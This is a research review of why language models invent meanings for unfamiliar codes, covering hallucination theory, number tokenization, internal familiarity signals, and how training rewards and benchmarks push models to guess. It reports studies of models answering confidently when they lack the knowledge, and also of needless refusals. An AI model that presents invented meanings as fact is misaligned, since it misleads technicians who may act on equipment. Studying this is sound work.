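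This answers the objection for arbitrary facts, but the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is false for systematic facts. A model that correctly splits an identifier it has never seen into its parts is also producing something new.

More training data helps with any code it includes, but Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still produces statements outside its training text. In one version of the 2023 result, which makes weaker assumptions, the bound shrinks as the training text grows and eventually guarantees nothing. Das and Srivastava derive bounds that don't shrink in this way.

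Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and ordinary text the other 1%. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, but by the usual measure of prediction it is worse than a model that always outputs ordinary text by at most about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. A model can therefore predict well without hallucinating often, so the proof has to assume calibration as well. They also concede that their form of calibration is too hard to compute for many models, so nobody can easily check whether a given chatbot satisfies the assumption.

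The theory is also highly idealized. The 2023 version assumes an unchanging world, error-free training text, at most one fact per document and no prompt. Kalai and colleagues later added prompts and "I don't know" answers, and they argue that errors in the training text would only raise the error rate. But Kalai and Vempala admit that some real-world complications could lower it, for example if models hallucinate less when documents contain several facts. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining which codes are at risk than for predicting how often a particular chatbot will be wrong.

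### How numbers become tokens

A number that a model has never seen is still made of familiar pieces. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes byte pair encoding, the usual way of choosing tokens. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. This gives haphazard results for numbers. For example, 710 may get its own token while 711 does not.

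Some developers replaced this with fixed rules. The table combines examples from Singh and Strouse with one from *IGC* (2025), a paper about adding a calculator to a language model.

| Rule for digits | Examples | 3012 | 838860817 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common chunks | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 | varies | varies |
| One digit per token | Llama 2, Mistral (2023) | 3, 0, 1, 2 | nine tokens |
| Groups of three from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B | 301, 2 | 838, 860, 817 |

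When numbers are split into groups of up to three digits, 1,110 tokens are enough to write every possible number. Most of these tokens are probably common in training text, so an unfamiliar number such as 838860817 is made of the same kinds of tokens as a well-known one.

How digits are grouped can affect arithmetic. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. Grouping from the left splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, so a token's position no longer shows whether it holds thousands or millions. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, makes the software group from the right. In the March 2023 models, this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

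Other separators, such as a number sign, worked about as well as commas when they grouped the digits from the right. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, which suggests that the improvement came from the grouping rather than from the commas or the extra tokens.

GPT-3.5's errors were also surprisingly regular. When the digits were grouped from the left and the sum had more digits than either number being added, accuracy fell to about 8%. In nearly all the failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. Most of the remaining errors were off by one, usually in the last digit of a token.

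These results concern addition in 2023 models, and the effect was weaker in GPT-4. But *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, describes the splitting of numbers as a persistent bottleneck.

The addition experiments didn't test codes, so applying their results to codes is an inference. Dividing 838860817 by 4,194,304 is arithmetic too, so poor digit grouping might cause a model to get the type or instance wrong. Grouping from the left also splits 3012 into 301 and 2, which separates the two digits of slave 12. Writing the code as 3,012 would keep them together and might help a model apply the manual's rule.

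Models can overcome some problems with tokens by working step by step. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, a word that models may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. A model could work through the division of 838860817 in the same way, but no series of steps would take it from "type 200" to the vendor's meaning.

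## Does a model register internally that a code is unknown to it?

A model that cannot work out what type 200 means could still decline to answer if its computation distinguishes codes it learned from codes it did not. Researchers have found internal signals that make this distinction for the names of people, films, songs and cities, but a search in October 2026 found no study that looked for such a signal while a model was giving a code's meaning.

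A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and revises the list in successive steps called layers. By the middle layers, the list at the last token of a name holds information about the whole name. Researchers can record these numbers, look for patterns that accompany familiar or unfamiliar names, and then alter them to see whether the model's answer changes.

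### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for these patterns with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of recurring patterns:

activations ≈ constant + a₁ × d₁ + a₂ × d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as the list of activations, and each a is the strength of that direction at the current token. The autoencoder has more directions than there are activations, but its training penalizes every strength above zero, so only a few directions are active at once. This makes each direction more likely to match something a person can name.

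The researchers asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then gave each direction a score:

separation score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active.

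A direction active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 75 percentage points for unknown names. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known names. Directions were ranked by their lowest score across the four kinds of name, and the top one was chosen, to avoid picking a direction specific to, say, films. The best directions were in the middle layers.

In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" direction was active on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" direction was active on the altered versions Michael Joordan, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" direction was also active more often than the "known" direction on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

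The researchers next tested whether the directions affect answers, by adding a large multiple of one direction at a time to the activations at the end of the name and the end of the question. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions about unknown names, some of which the model already declined to answer. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four kinds of name, and it also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when they added the "known" direction.

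However, adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly over the 100 questions, while altering the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" direction reduced them a great deal. Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

Attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, are part of the explanation. Some of them move facts from the name to the place where the answer begins, and these heads drew less on unknown names than on known ones. Adding the "unknown" direction made them draw less on a known name too.

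The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, yet the directions they found controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training repurposed an existing recognition mechanism. If so, a model could have the mechanism for codes without having learned to use it to decline. The signal also had little influence on the model's reports about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

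### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more interpretable replacement for part of the model. This replacement consists of 30 million "features", which play much the same role as directions. They then traced which features activated or suppressed which others as the model produced an answer.

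Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. But when a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. The tracing suggests that the format of a user's question is enough to activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model is inclined to decline by default. A name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Batkin's name doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the model declines.

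This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who is less famous and is one of the study's authors. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, but none were for Batson. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the features' strength.

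| Question | Usual answer | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes answers "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen "unknown name" | Still does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Invents an answer |
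| A paper by Karpathy | Names a paper by others | Weaken "known answer" | Eventually declines |

The third row does not fit the account well, and it differs from the result in Gemma, where the "unknown" direction did cause refusals about a famous player. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

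### When the signal does not lead to a refusal

A later experiment supports the link between familiarity and declining to answer. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested Gemma-4-12B on Polish questions about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 made-up athletes. He computed a familiarity direction by subtracting the average activations for obscure and made-up athletes from the average for famous ones. Subtracting a large multiple of this direction during generation raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it cut refusals about obscure and made-up athletes from 73% to zero, and the model invented fluent biographies for them. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals and often turned the text into gibberish.

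In most of the models he tested, the signal had no such effect. In the largest models of four families, a simple classifier that read the activations before the answer began separated real names from made-up ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen made-up one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the models from three of the families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, did not refuse once in 1,600 answers each. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but 3% of the time for cities. It seems to have learned to decline biographical questions rather than questions about unfamiliar subjects in general.

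An earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), likewise found that Bielik models wrote biographies of made-up athletes even though their activations almost perfectly identified the names as unfamiliar. The signal scored obscure real people and made-up ones about the same, so it indicated whether a name was familiar, not whether the person existed. A similar signal for codes would not distinguish object 3012, which is real but rare, from object 2150, which doesn't exist. It could still be useful, because the technician needs to check the manual in both cases.

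### Recognizing a format without the entry

A code's format can be familiar even when the code itself is not. The letters and year in CVE-2016-3722 appear in many texts, but the full identifier may appear in only a few. One hypothesis is that a familiar format triggers recognition, as Karpathy's name did. The model would then treat the question as answerable and supply a meaning, although it has never learned the entry. "Modbus register 3012" might have the same effect because it resembles thousands of lines in manuals.

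Models can learn a format without learning its entries. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined the software packages that small coding models named for the programming language Go. The models mostly gave web addresses, and most of these were on github.com or golang.org, which host most Go packages. But in the model examined in detail, more than half of the GitHub addresses were invented. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found that models sometimes gave publications well-formed but invalid DOIs, the standard identifiers for articles. Many of the invented SNOMED CT codes in the Born study also looked like real ones. All this evidence comes from models writing identifiers, so it does not show that reading one in a familiar format suppresses a refusal.

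Some findings on names count against the hypothesis. *20 Angry Men* differs from a famous title only in its number, and "Turquoise Submarine" keeps the pattern of a famous song, but both activated the "unknown" direction, so a familiar pattern was not enough for recognition in these cases. In Haiku, a feature for first names in general helped activate the "unknown name" features, so having the form of a name made a refusal more likely. Code formats could work the same way if training had included enough examples of declining to interpret codes.

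Alternatively, the model may register that the entry is unfamiliar but never have learned to decline questions about codes, much as Gemma-4-12B rarely declined questions about cities. Lee and Lindsey's reading test weakly supports this explanation, because six models that had labelled every fake code could still identify some of the fakes when asked.

A third possibility is that the model has no internal signal that the code is unknown. The digits in 3012 are common in other contexts, and the tokenizer may split the number into separate tokens. The activations might then reflect that the digits are familiar, but not whether the model has learned a meaning for the code.

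### Studies that come close to codes

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four small models about invented subjects, with 200 prompts for each of 15 kinds of question. One subject was a star called Bolo-03459, whose name looks like a catalogue entry. When asked for its constellation, a model answered Scorpius. The format hypothesis predicts this, but there are only 88 constellations, which also makes it easy to guess. The prompt asked for a single short phrase, which may also have discouraged refusals.

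How often the models invented an answer depended on the kind of question. For each kind, Lu and colleagues used real examples to fit a formula that predicts the activations for the answer from those for the subject:

predicted answer = W × subject + b,

where W is a table of numbers and b is a constant list. They scored the formula on examples left out of the fitting, by how much closer its prediction came to the real answer than the subject's own activations did. The higher the score, the more often the models gave invented subjects an answer instead of declining. The correlations were 0.58 to 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. The researchers suggest that such a formula makes a plausible answer easy to produce for any subject, even an unknown one, but they did not test this by intervening in the models.

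This suggests models may find it easier to decline questions about codes, since no formula can predict arbitrary meanings. But the constant b can raise the score just by pointing to the region where all the answers lie, as it might for constellations. The same may happen with questions about a register's unit, because the answer is nearly always a degree, a percentage or one of a few dozen other units. Lu and colleagues controlled for how concentrated the answers were and still found a relation, although they could not fully separate the two effects.

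The closest study of activations at actual codes is *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026). Li, Ma and Wang gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B the names and descriptions of entries in two public security registries, ATT&CK for attack techniques and CWE for software weaknesses, and asked for the identifiers. A classifier using the activations at the identifiers detected responses that contained a nonexistent one, with an AUROC of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.91 for Llama.

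That result may not reflect an internal mark of an unfamiliar code, because the text of the identifiers alone gave 0.98 for Qwen. When the researchers combined all the information available outside the activations, the scores were 0.989 and 0.971, and adding the activations raised them by only 0.002 and 0.004. The same identifier could also appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier may have memorized particular fakes. Li and colleagues state that their data do not support an estimate for identifiers the classifier had not seen. The models had also written these codes themselves, whereas the technician's question supplies the code and asks for its meaning.

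One small behavioral test points the other way from Bolo-03459. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) gave a coding model ten prompts naming made-up software packages, and the model tried to install only one under the requested name. The study counts the other nine as refusals, but the model generally substituted another package, such as the real pdfplumber, and some substitutes were themselves invented or suspicious. Package names also contain words that hint at their purpose, so substitutes are easier to find for them than for bare numbers.

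### What would test the hypothesis

An experiment would need codes that can show whether a model recognizes the specific entry or only the format. CVE identifiers are suitable because the registry is public and fakes are easy to make. The last column of the table gives the predictions if a familiar format is enough for the model to recognize a code.

| Code in the question | Format | Entry | Prediction |
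|---|---|---|---|
| CVE identifier of a famous flaw | Familiar | Familiar | Strong "known" signal, correct meaning |
| CVE identifier of an obscure flaw | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Strong "known" signal, invented meaning |
| CVE identifier never assigned | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Strong "known" signal, invented meaning |
| Same digits after a made-up prefix | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Weak "known" signal, more refusals |

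The prompt should be an open question rather than a form with fields to fill in, because a form would push the model to answer. Researchers would record the activations before the answer begins and then weaken the "known" direction, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Karpathy. If the model then declined to interpret the unassigned identifiers, that would support the hypothesis. If the "known" signal was weak for those identifiers from the start and the model answered anyway, the rival explanation would fit better. For building controls, the same comparison could use "Modbus register 3012" and a register in an invented protocol.

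Codes would have an advantage over names in such a test. Brzezinka found that a classifier using only the letters of a name could separate real names from made-up ones with an AUROC of 0.79, so part of the apparent familiarity signal may come from spelling. Fake serial numbers drawn from the same range as real ones would contain far fewer such clues.

A plain classifier or a difference of averages might detect whether a model has learned a code better than a sparse autoencoder would. *Position* (2025), a paper in favor of sparse autoencoders, accepts that they do worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept specified in advance, and "a code the model has learned" is such a concept. A test that stopped before the first word of the answer could also miss internal signs of whether the answer is true. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that when a model lacks the relevant knowledge,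 these signs often come from the answer itself and not from the question.

Even a clear internal signal that a model recognizes a code would not show that the meaning it gives is right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that when two small models made errors based on strong associations with a familiar subject, their activations looked much like those for correct recall. For the Llama model, detectors separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors with no such association. If the familiar format of a CVE identifier does trigger recognition, an invented meaning for it might be just as hard to detect.

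Nearly all the models whose activations these studies examined have 14 billion weights or fewer, and none is among the leading models of 2026. The effects Ferrando and colleagues found were already weaker in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2B version. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on most leading models because their developers do not release the weights.

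## Why does a model guess instead of saying that it does not know, and can training change this?

Even if a model's activations mark a code as unfamiliar, the model still has to produce some text in reply. Whether it guesses or declines to answer depends heavily on finetuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Finetuning can teach either response, depending on which answers the training examples contain and how the developers score the model's attempts.

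### The default guess

For *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. They measured familiarity by testing the base model beforehand. For trivia questions, they sampled twelve answers to each and counted the wrong ones. For multiple-choice questions, they checked how much probability the model gave to the correct letter.

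Finetuning adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the example answers. On a familiar question, the model can lower the loss by using what it learned earlier. On an unfamiliar question, little in its weights connects the question to the answer, but it can still lower the loss by learning which answers are common among such questions. Kang and colleagues propose that it learns a single default guess for all of them:

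default guess = the P that minimizes loss(P, answer 1) + loss(P, answer 2) + …

P is a list of probabilities for the possible answers, and the sum covers only the unfamiliar examples. The questions do not appear in the formula, so the guess is the same for every question.

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example answer. The total loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs. Suppose half of the unfamiliar examples have the answer B and half have C. A model that gives B and C 50% each has an average loss of 0.69 per example, while a model that gives A, B, C and D 25% each has an average loss of 1.39.

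The researchers tested this on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions. They finetuned one version of the model on examples whose answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For a second version, they kept the answers to familiar examples evenly spread but chose unfamiliar examples whose answers were half B and half C. Both versions favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter and the second's towards 50% B and 50% C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

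They then finetuned three versions on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers.

| Answers in the finetuning examples | Result on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, attached without regard to familiarity | A mixture that did not change with familiarity |

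The last version was trained on "I don't know" just as often as the version that learned to decline at the right time. But its training didn't link the phrase to unfamiliar questions, so it also declined to answer familiar ones.

The same mechanism could explain why a model might invent a temperature reading for object 3012. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on questions about registers that the base model knows nothing about, each paired with the correct meaning from a manual. The model could not learn from these examples why one register holds a temperature and another a pressure, but it would learn to answer questions about registers with a short, definite meaning. If 60% of the meanings were temperatures, its default guess would be a temperature 60% of the time.

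Kang and colleagues did not test codes, so this is an extrapolation. Their test questions also came from the same collections as the finetuning examples, so the results do not show whether a model that learns to decline unfamiliar trivia questions will also decline questions about unfamiliar codes.

### An address that kept coming back

A model that falls back on a default guess should give the same answer to many different questions. Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, report such a pattern. They hid a network address in each of 336 JavaScript programs and disguised it in twelve ways, from simple encoding to encryption. They asked five models, mostly from 2024, whether each program contained an address. The models could answer YES, NO or DON'T KNOW, and had to give the address if they answered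 YES.

Morales and colleagues list 225 invented values, and 206 of them are the same private address, 192.168.17.101. Private addresses are for use inside a local network. They suggest that models that cannot decode the hidden data use a private address as a plausible default.

The paper's other figures do not fit this explanation well. Nearly all the invented values came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered YES to 38.5% of the queries. The address was unencrypted in five of the thirteen versions of each program, counting the original, which is also 38.5%. According to the paper, Gemini detected an address in all of these versions, so almost none of its YES answers were for encrypted ones. The repeated address therefore probably came from programs where the real one was readable or lightly encoded, so it may have been a decoding mistake. The prompt also included a sample of the required format,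 and Gemini may have copied an address from there if it contained one.

On encrypted programs, the models hardly ever invented an address and mostly answered NO or DON'T KNOW. NO was also wrong, because every program contained an address. Unlike the form in the CVE study, this prompt explicitly allowed for uncertainty, but two of the five models, Gemini and Grok-2, never answered DON'T KNOW in more than 4,300 queries each. The small model Command-R7B gave that answer 625 times.

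### Rewards for guessing

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Kang and colleagues finetuned more versions of Llama 2 7B this way, using two scoring rules. Both rules gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. One also deducted 3 points for abstaining, while the other gave zero.

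On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess earns an average of

¼ × 2 − ¾ × 3 = −1.75 points.

Guessing is therefore better than abstaining when the penalty for abstaining is 3 points, and worse when there is no penalty. As questions became less familiar, the versions trained with the penalty guessed more, and those trained without it abstained more. The same difference appeared on trivia questions.

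More generally, an answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, on average. If abstaining scores −3, guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming the vendor's meaning for type 200. If abstaining scores 0, answering is better only when p is above 60%.

This assumes that the scoring rule reliably separates right answers from wrong ones. For long answers, developers often leave the scoring to a reward model, which is trained to predict how good an answer is. Kang and colleagues found that reward models have default guesses too. A reward model drifted towards a high score for any unfamiliar answer if the unfamiliar examples in its training were all correct, and towards a low score if they were all incorrect. A reward model unfamiliar with a vendor's registry could therefore reward an assistant for inventing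 an entry. Overestimated scores did more damage than underestimated ones, and reward models designed to score unfamiliar material cautiously led to more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

### Why tests favor guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare language models penalize abstention. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore rank higher than one that has learned the same facts but abstains.

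Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its rubric such an answer might score lower than an answer rated fair that contained false claims. They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination will not help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

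They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table applies this to a random guess among 40 equally likely meanings, which is right 2.5% of the time, and to an answer that is right 80% of the time.

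| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score, 2.5% chance | Expected score, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.025 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.95 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.9 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.75 | −1.0 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3. The same formula can be applied to the experiment with Llama 2, where a correct answer gained 2 points and an error lost 3. That is a penalty of 1.5 per point gained, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.6.

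Earlier tests have also penalized errors, but most did not tell the model how large the penalty was. Without that information, no single way of answering is best, because a larger penalty favors a more cautious model. If the test states a threshold, one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check it by comparing a model's correct answers and errors at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

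For an assistant that can search documents, guessing is still the best strategy if the search fails and the scoring rule gives no credit for "I don't know".

The argument shows which strategy earns the most points, but it doesn't measure how strongly benchmark scores have shaped any commercial model. The experiments on Llama 2 support the idea that rewards can produce guessing, although they used a much smaller model and rewards chosen for the purpose. Kalai's coauthor Santosh Vempala said in a talk about the work that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

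A threshold also works only if the model's confidence is roughly right. A model that is 95% confident in an invented meaning will give it even at a threshold of 90%. Telling a model to answer only if it knows does not always work either. When Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### Does reasoning training help?

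Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that this made two models worse at noticing that information was missing. They tested 20 models released up to early 2025 on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed ignorance, asked for more information or pointed out what was wrong with the question.

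One of their examples asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. "Object 3012 reads 47" is similar if the technician does not name the device. The researchers call this underspecified context, because the question would have an answer if the user supplied the missing detail. A question about object 2150, which the manual does not list, fits another of their categories, questions with a false premise. Models often failed to abstain on both types.

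The comparison of reasoning models paired each of two ordinary chat models with a version of it finetuned for reasoning. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. The researchers had made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final sentence. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

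Longer chains of reasoning generally made s1.1, one of the reasoning models, more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained no more often, and sometimes less often, on unanswerable ones. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models' internal states indicated whether a problem was solvable, but the models failed to abstain when it was not.

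Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example conversations and on human preferences generally improved abstention, but it made the model worse at handling questions with missing context. The drop was sharpest after the example conversations, perhaps because few of them contained such questions. This matters for technicians, who often leave out the name of the device. A later stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, reduced abstention. This fits the incentive argument, though the researchers did not test whether changing the rewards would reverse the drop.

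Model size made almost no difference to how often models abstained. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more when a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, described situations in which they should abstain, and needless abstentions did not increase significantly. A small Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That is probably accurate enough to detect a large difference between models, but not a small one.

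These results are for models well over a year old, and both reasoning models in the main comparison were finetuned versions of open-weight chat models. The results show that reasoning training can reduce abstention, but newer results suggest that it doesn't have to.

### How current models behave

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that penalizes errors, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. Its original version had 6,000 questions on subjects including health, law, engineering and software, and the models had to answer without searching. The instructions said to answer only if confident and that abstaining was better than being wrong. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place (24.8 million Btu per short ton). This resembles a technician's question about a code, because the answer is short,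 exact and hard to work out.

The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not answered).

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. The rest of those questions are ones it declined to answer or got partly right. It therefore comes close to measuring what a model does when it lacks the knowledge.

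When Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models on AA-Omniscience in 2025, only three scored above zero, which is the score a program would get by always abstaining. Scores have risen a great deal since. By April 2026, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard scored 33, 26 and 20. In September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October, dropped the questions that had become too easy. This lowered most scores, but Gemini 4 Carbon still reached 54.

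Some of this progress came from models knowing more rather than guessing less. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 in late 2025 mainly because of its high accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The table shows what several models did per 100 questions. Many of the values are calculated from the published scores, so they are approximate and some rows do not add up to exactly 100.

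| Model and setting | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Not answered or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 53 | 40 | 7 | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | October 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

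Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model in October, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two thirds of the time instead of abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon was less accurate but guessed far less. It ran at a high reasoning setting, so a model can reason extensively and still abstain often. GPT-5.5 also used a lot of reasoning but rarely abstained, which suggests that other parts of training matter more. The benchmark does not compare the same model before and after reasoning training, so it cannot isolate the effect of that training.

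Every question in the benchmark has a documented answer, so its results apply more to real but obscure codes, such as object 3012, than to codes that do not exist or whose registry is private. Dasu and colleagues found in 2026 that even large open-weight models usually made up an answer when asked about invented software packages and protocols. A model that rarely hallucinates about obscure facts may therefore still hallucinate often about things that do not exist.

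### What abstention costs

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question. The lowest rate on the leaderboard in September was 1%, by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion weights. The lowest in October was 4%, by Gemini 4 Argon. Argon was not among the top three by net score, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly, and it must have declined or only partly answered at least half. It may have been able to recall some of the answers it declined to give, but the benchmark cannot detect this because it does not record whether a declined answer would have been right.

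Which model is preferable depends on how much harm an error does. With no penalty for errors, Claude Fable 5.1 would beat Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 points to 59 per 100 questions. If every error cancels one correct answer, Carbon wins by 54 to 46. With the 3-point penalty for a threshold of 0.75, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. With the 9-point penalty for a threshold of 0.9, the scores would be about 17 and −130. However, the instructions did not mention these penalties, and either model might have abstained more often if they had.

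A technician looking for ideas may want a guess, as long as the model labels it as a guess, but one who is about to change a setpoint or shut down a pump may prefer nine needless refusals to one invented meaning. No single rate of abstention suits both, which is one reason to state the threshold in the question.

### Training a model to decline codes

A developer could use the method that worked for trivia to train a model to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar codes. The developer would first ask the base model about thousands of codes from public registries, several times each, and compare its answers with the registries. The finetuning examples would then pair each code familiar to the model with its meaning and each unfamiliar code with "I don't know". Kang and colleagues' results suggest that matching the labels to the model's familiarity matters more than the number of refusals.

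Each model would need its own labels, because a larger model may be able to identify codes that a small one cannot. Finetuning the larger model on the small model's labels would teach it to decline to identify those codes.

Developers could also add fake codes, which are easy to generate in any quantity. But if every refusal in training involved a fake, the model might learn to recognize whatever distinguishes the fakes, such as an unusually high serial number, and could still invent meanings for real codes it had never learned. Including obscure real codes would reduce this risk.

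An alternative is to add the missing meanings to the finetuning examples, so that the model has less need to abstain. However, Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others, which found that finetuning on new information may reduce hallucinations at first and then increase them. A possible explanation, based on Kang and colleagues' account, is that unfamiliar examples also teach the model to answer unfamiliar questions with definite statements. A company that finetunes a model on its own point list could therefore improve its answers for codes on the list while encouraging it to invent meanings for other codes.

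Training a model to state its confidence would give users more information than a plain refusal, because they could decide for themselves how much confidence to require. Kirichenko and colleagues cite research in which finetuning made stated confidence more accurate, but also several studies in which stated confidence was a poor guide to uncertainty and did not generalize well.

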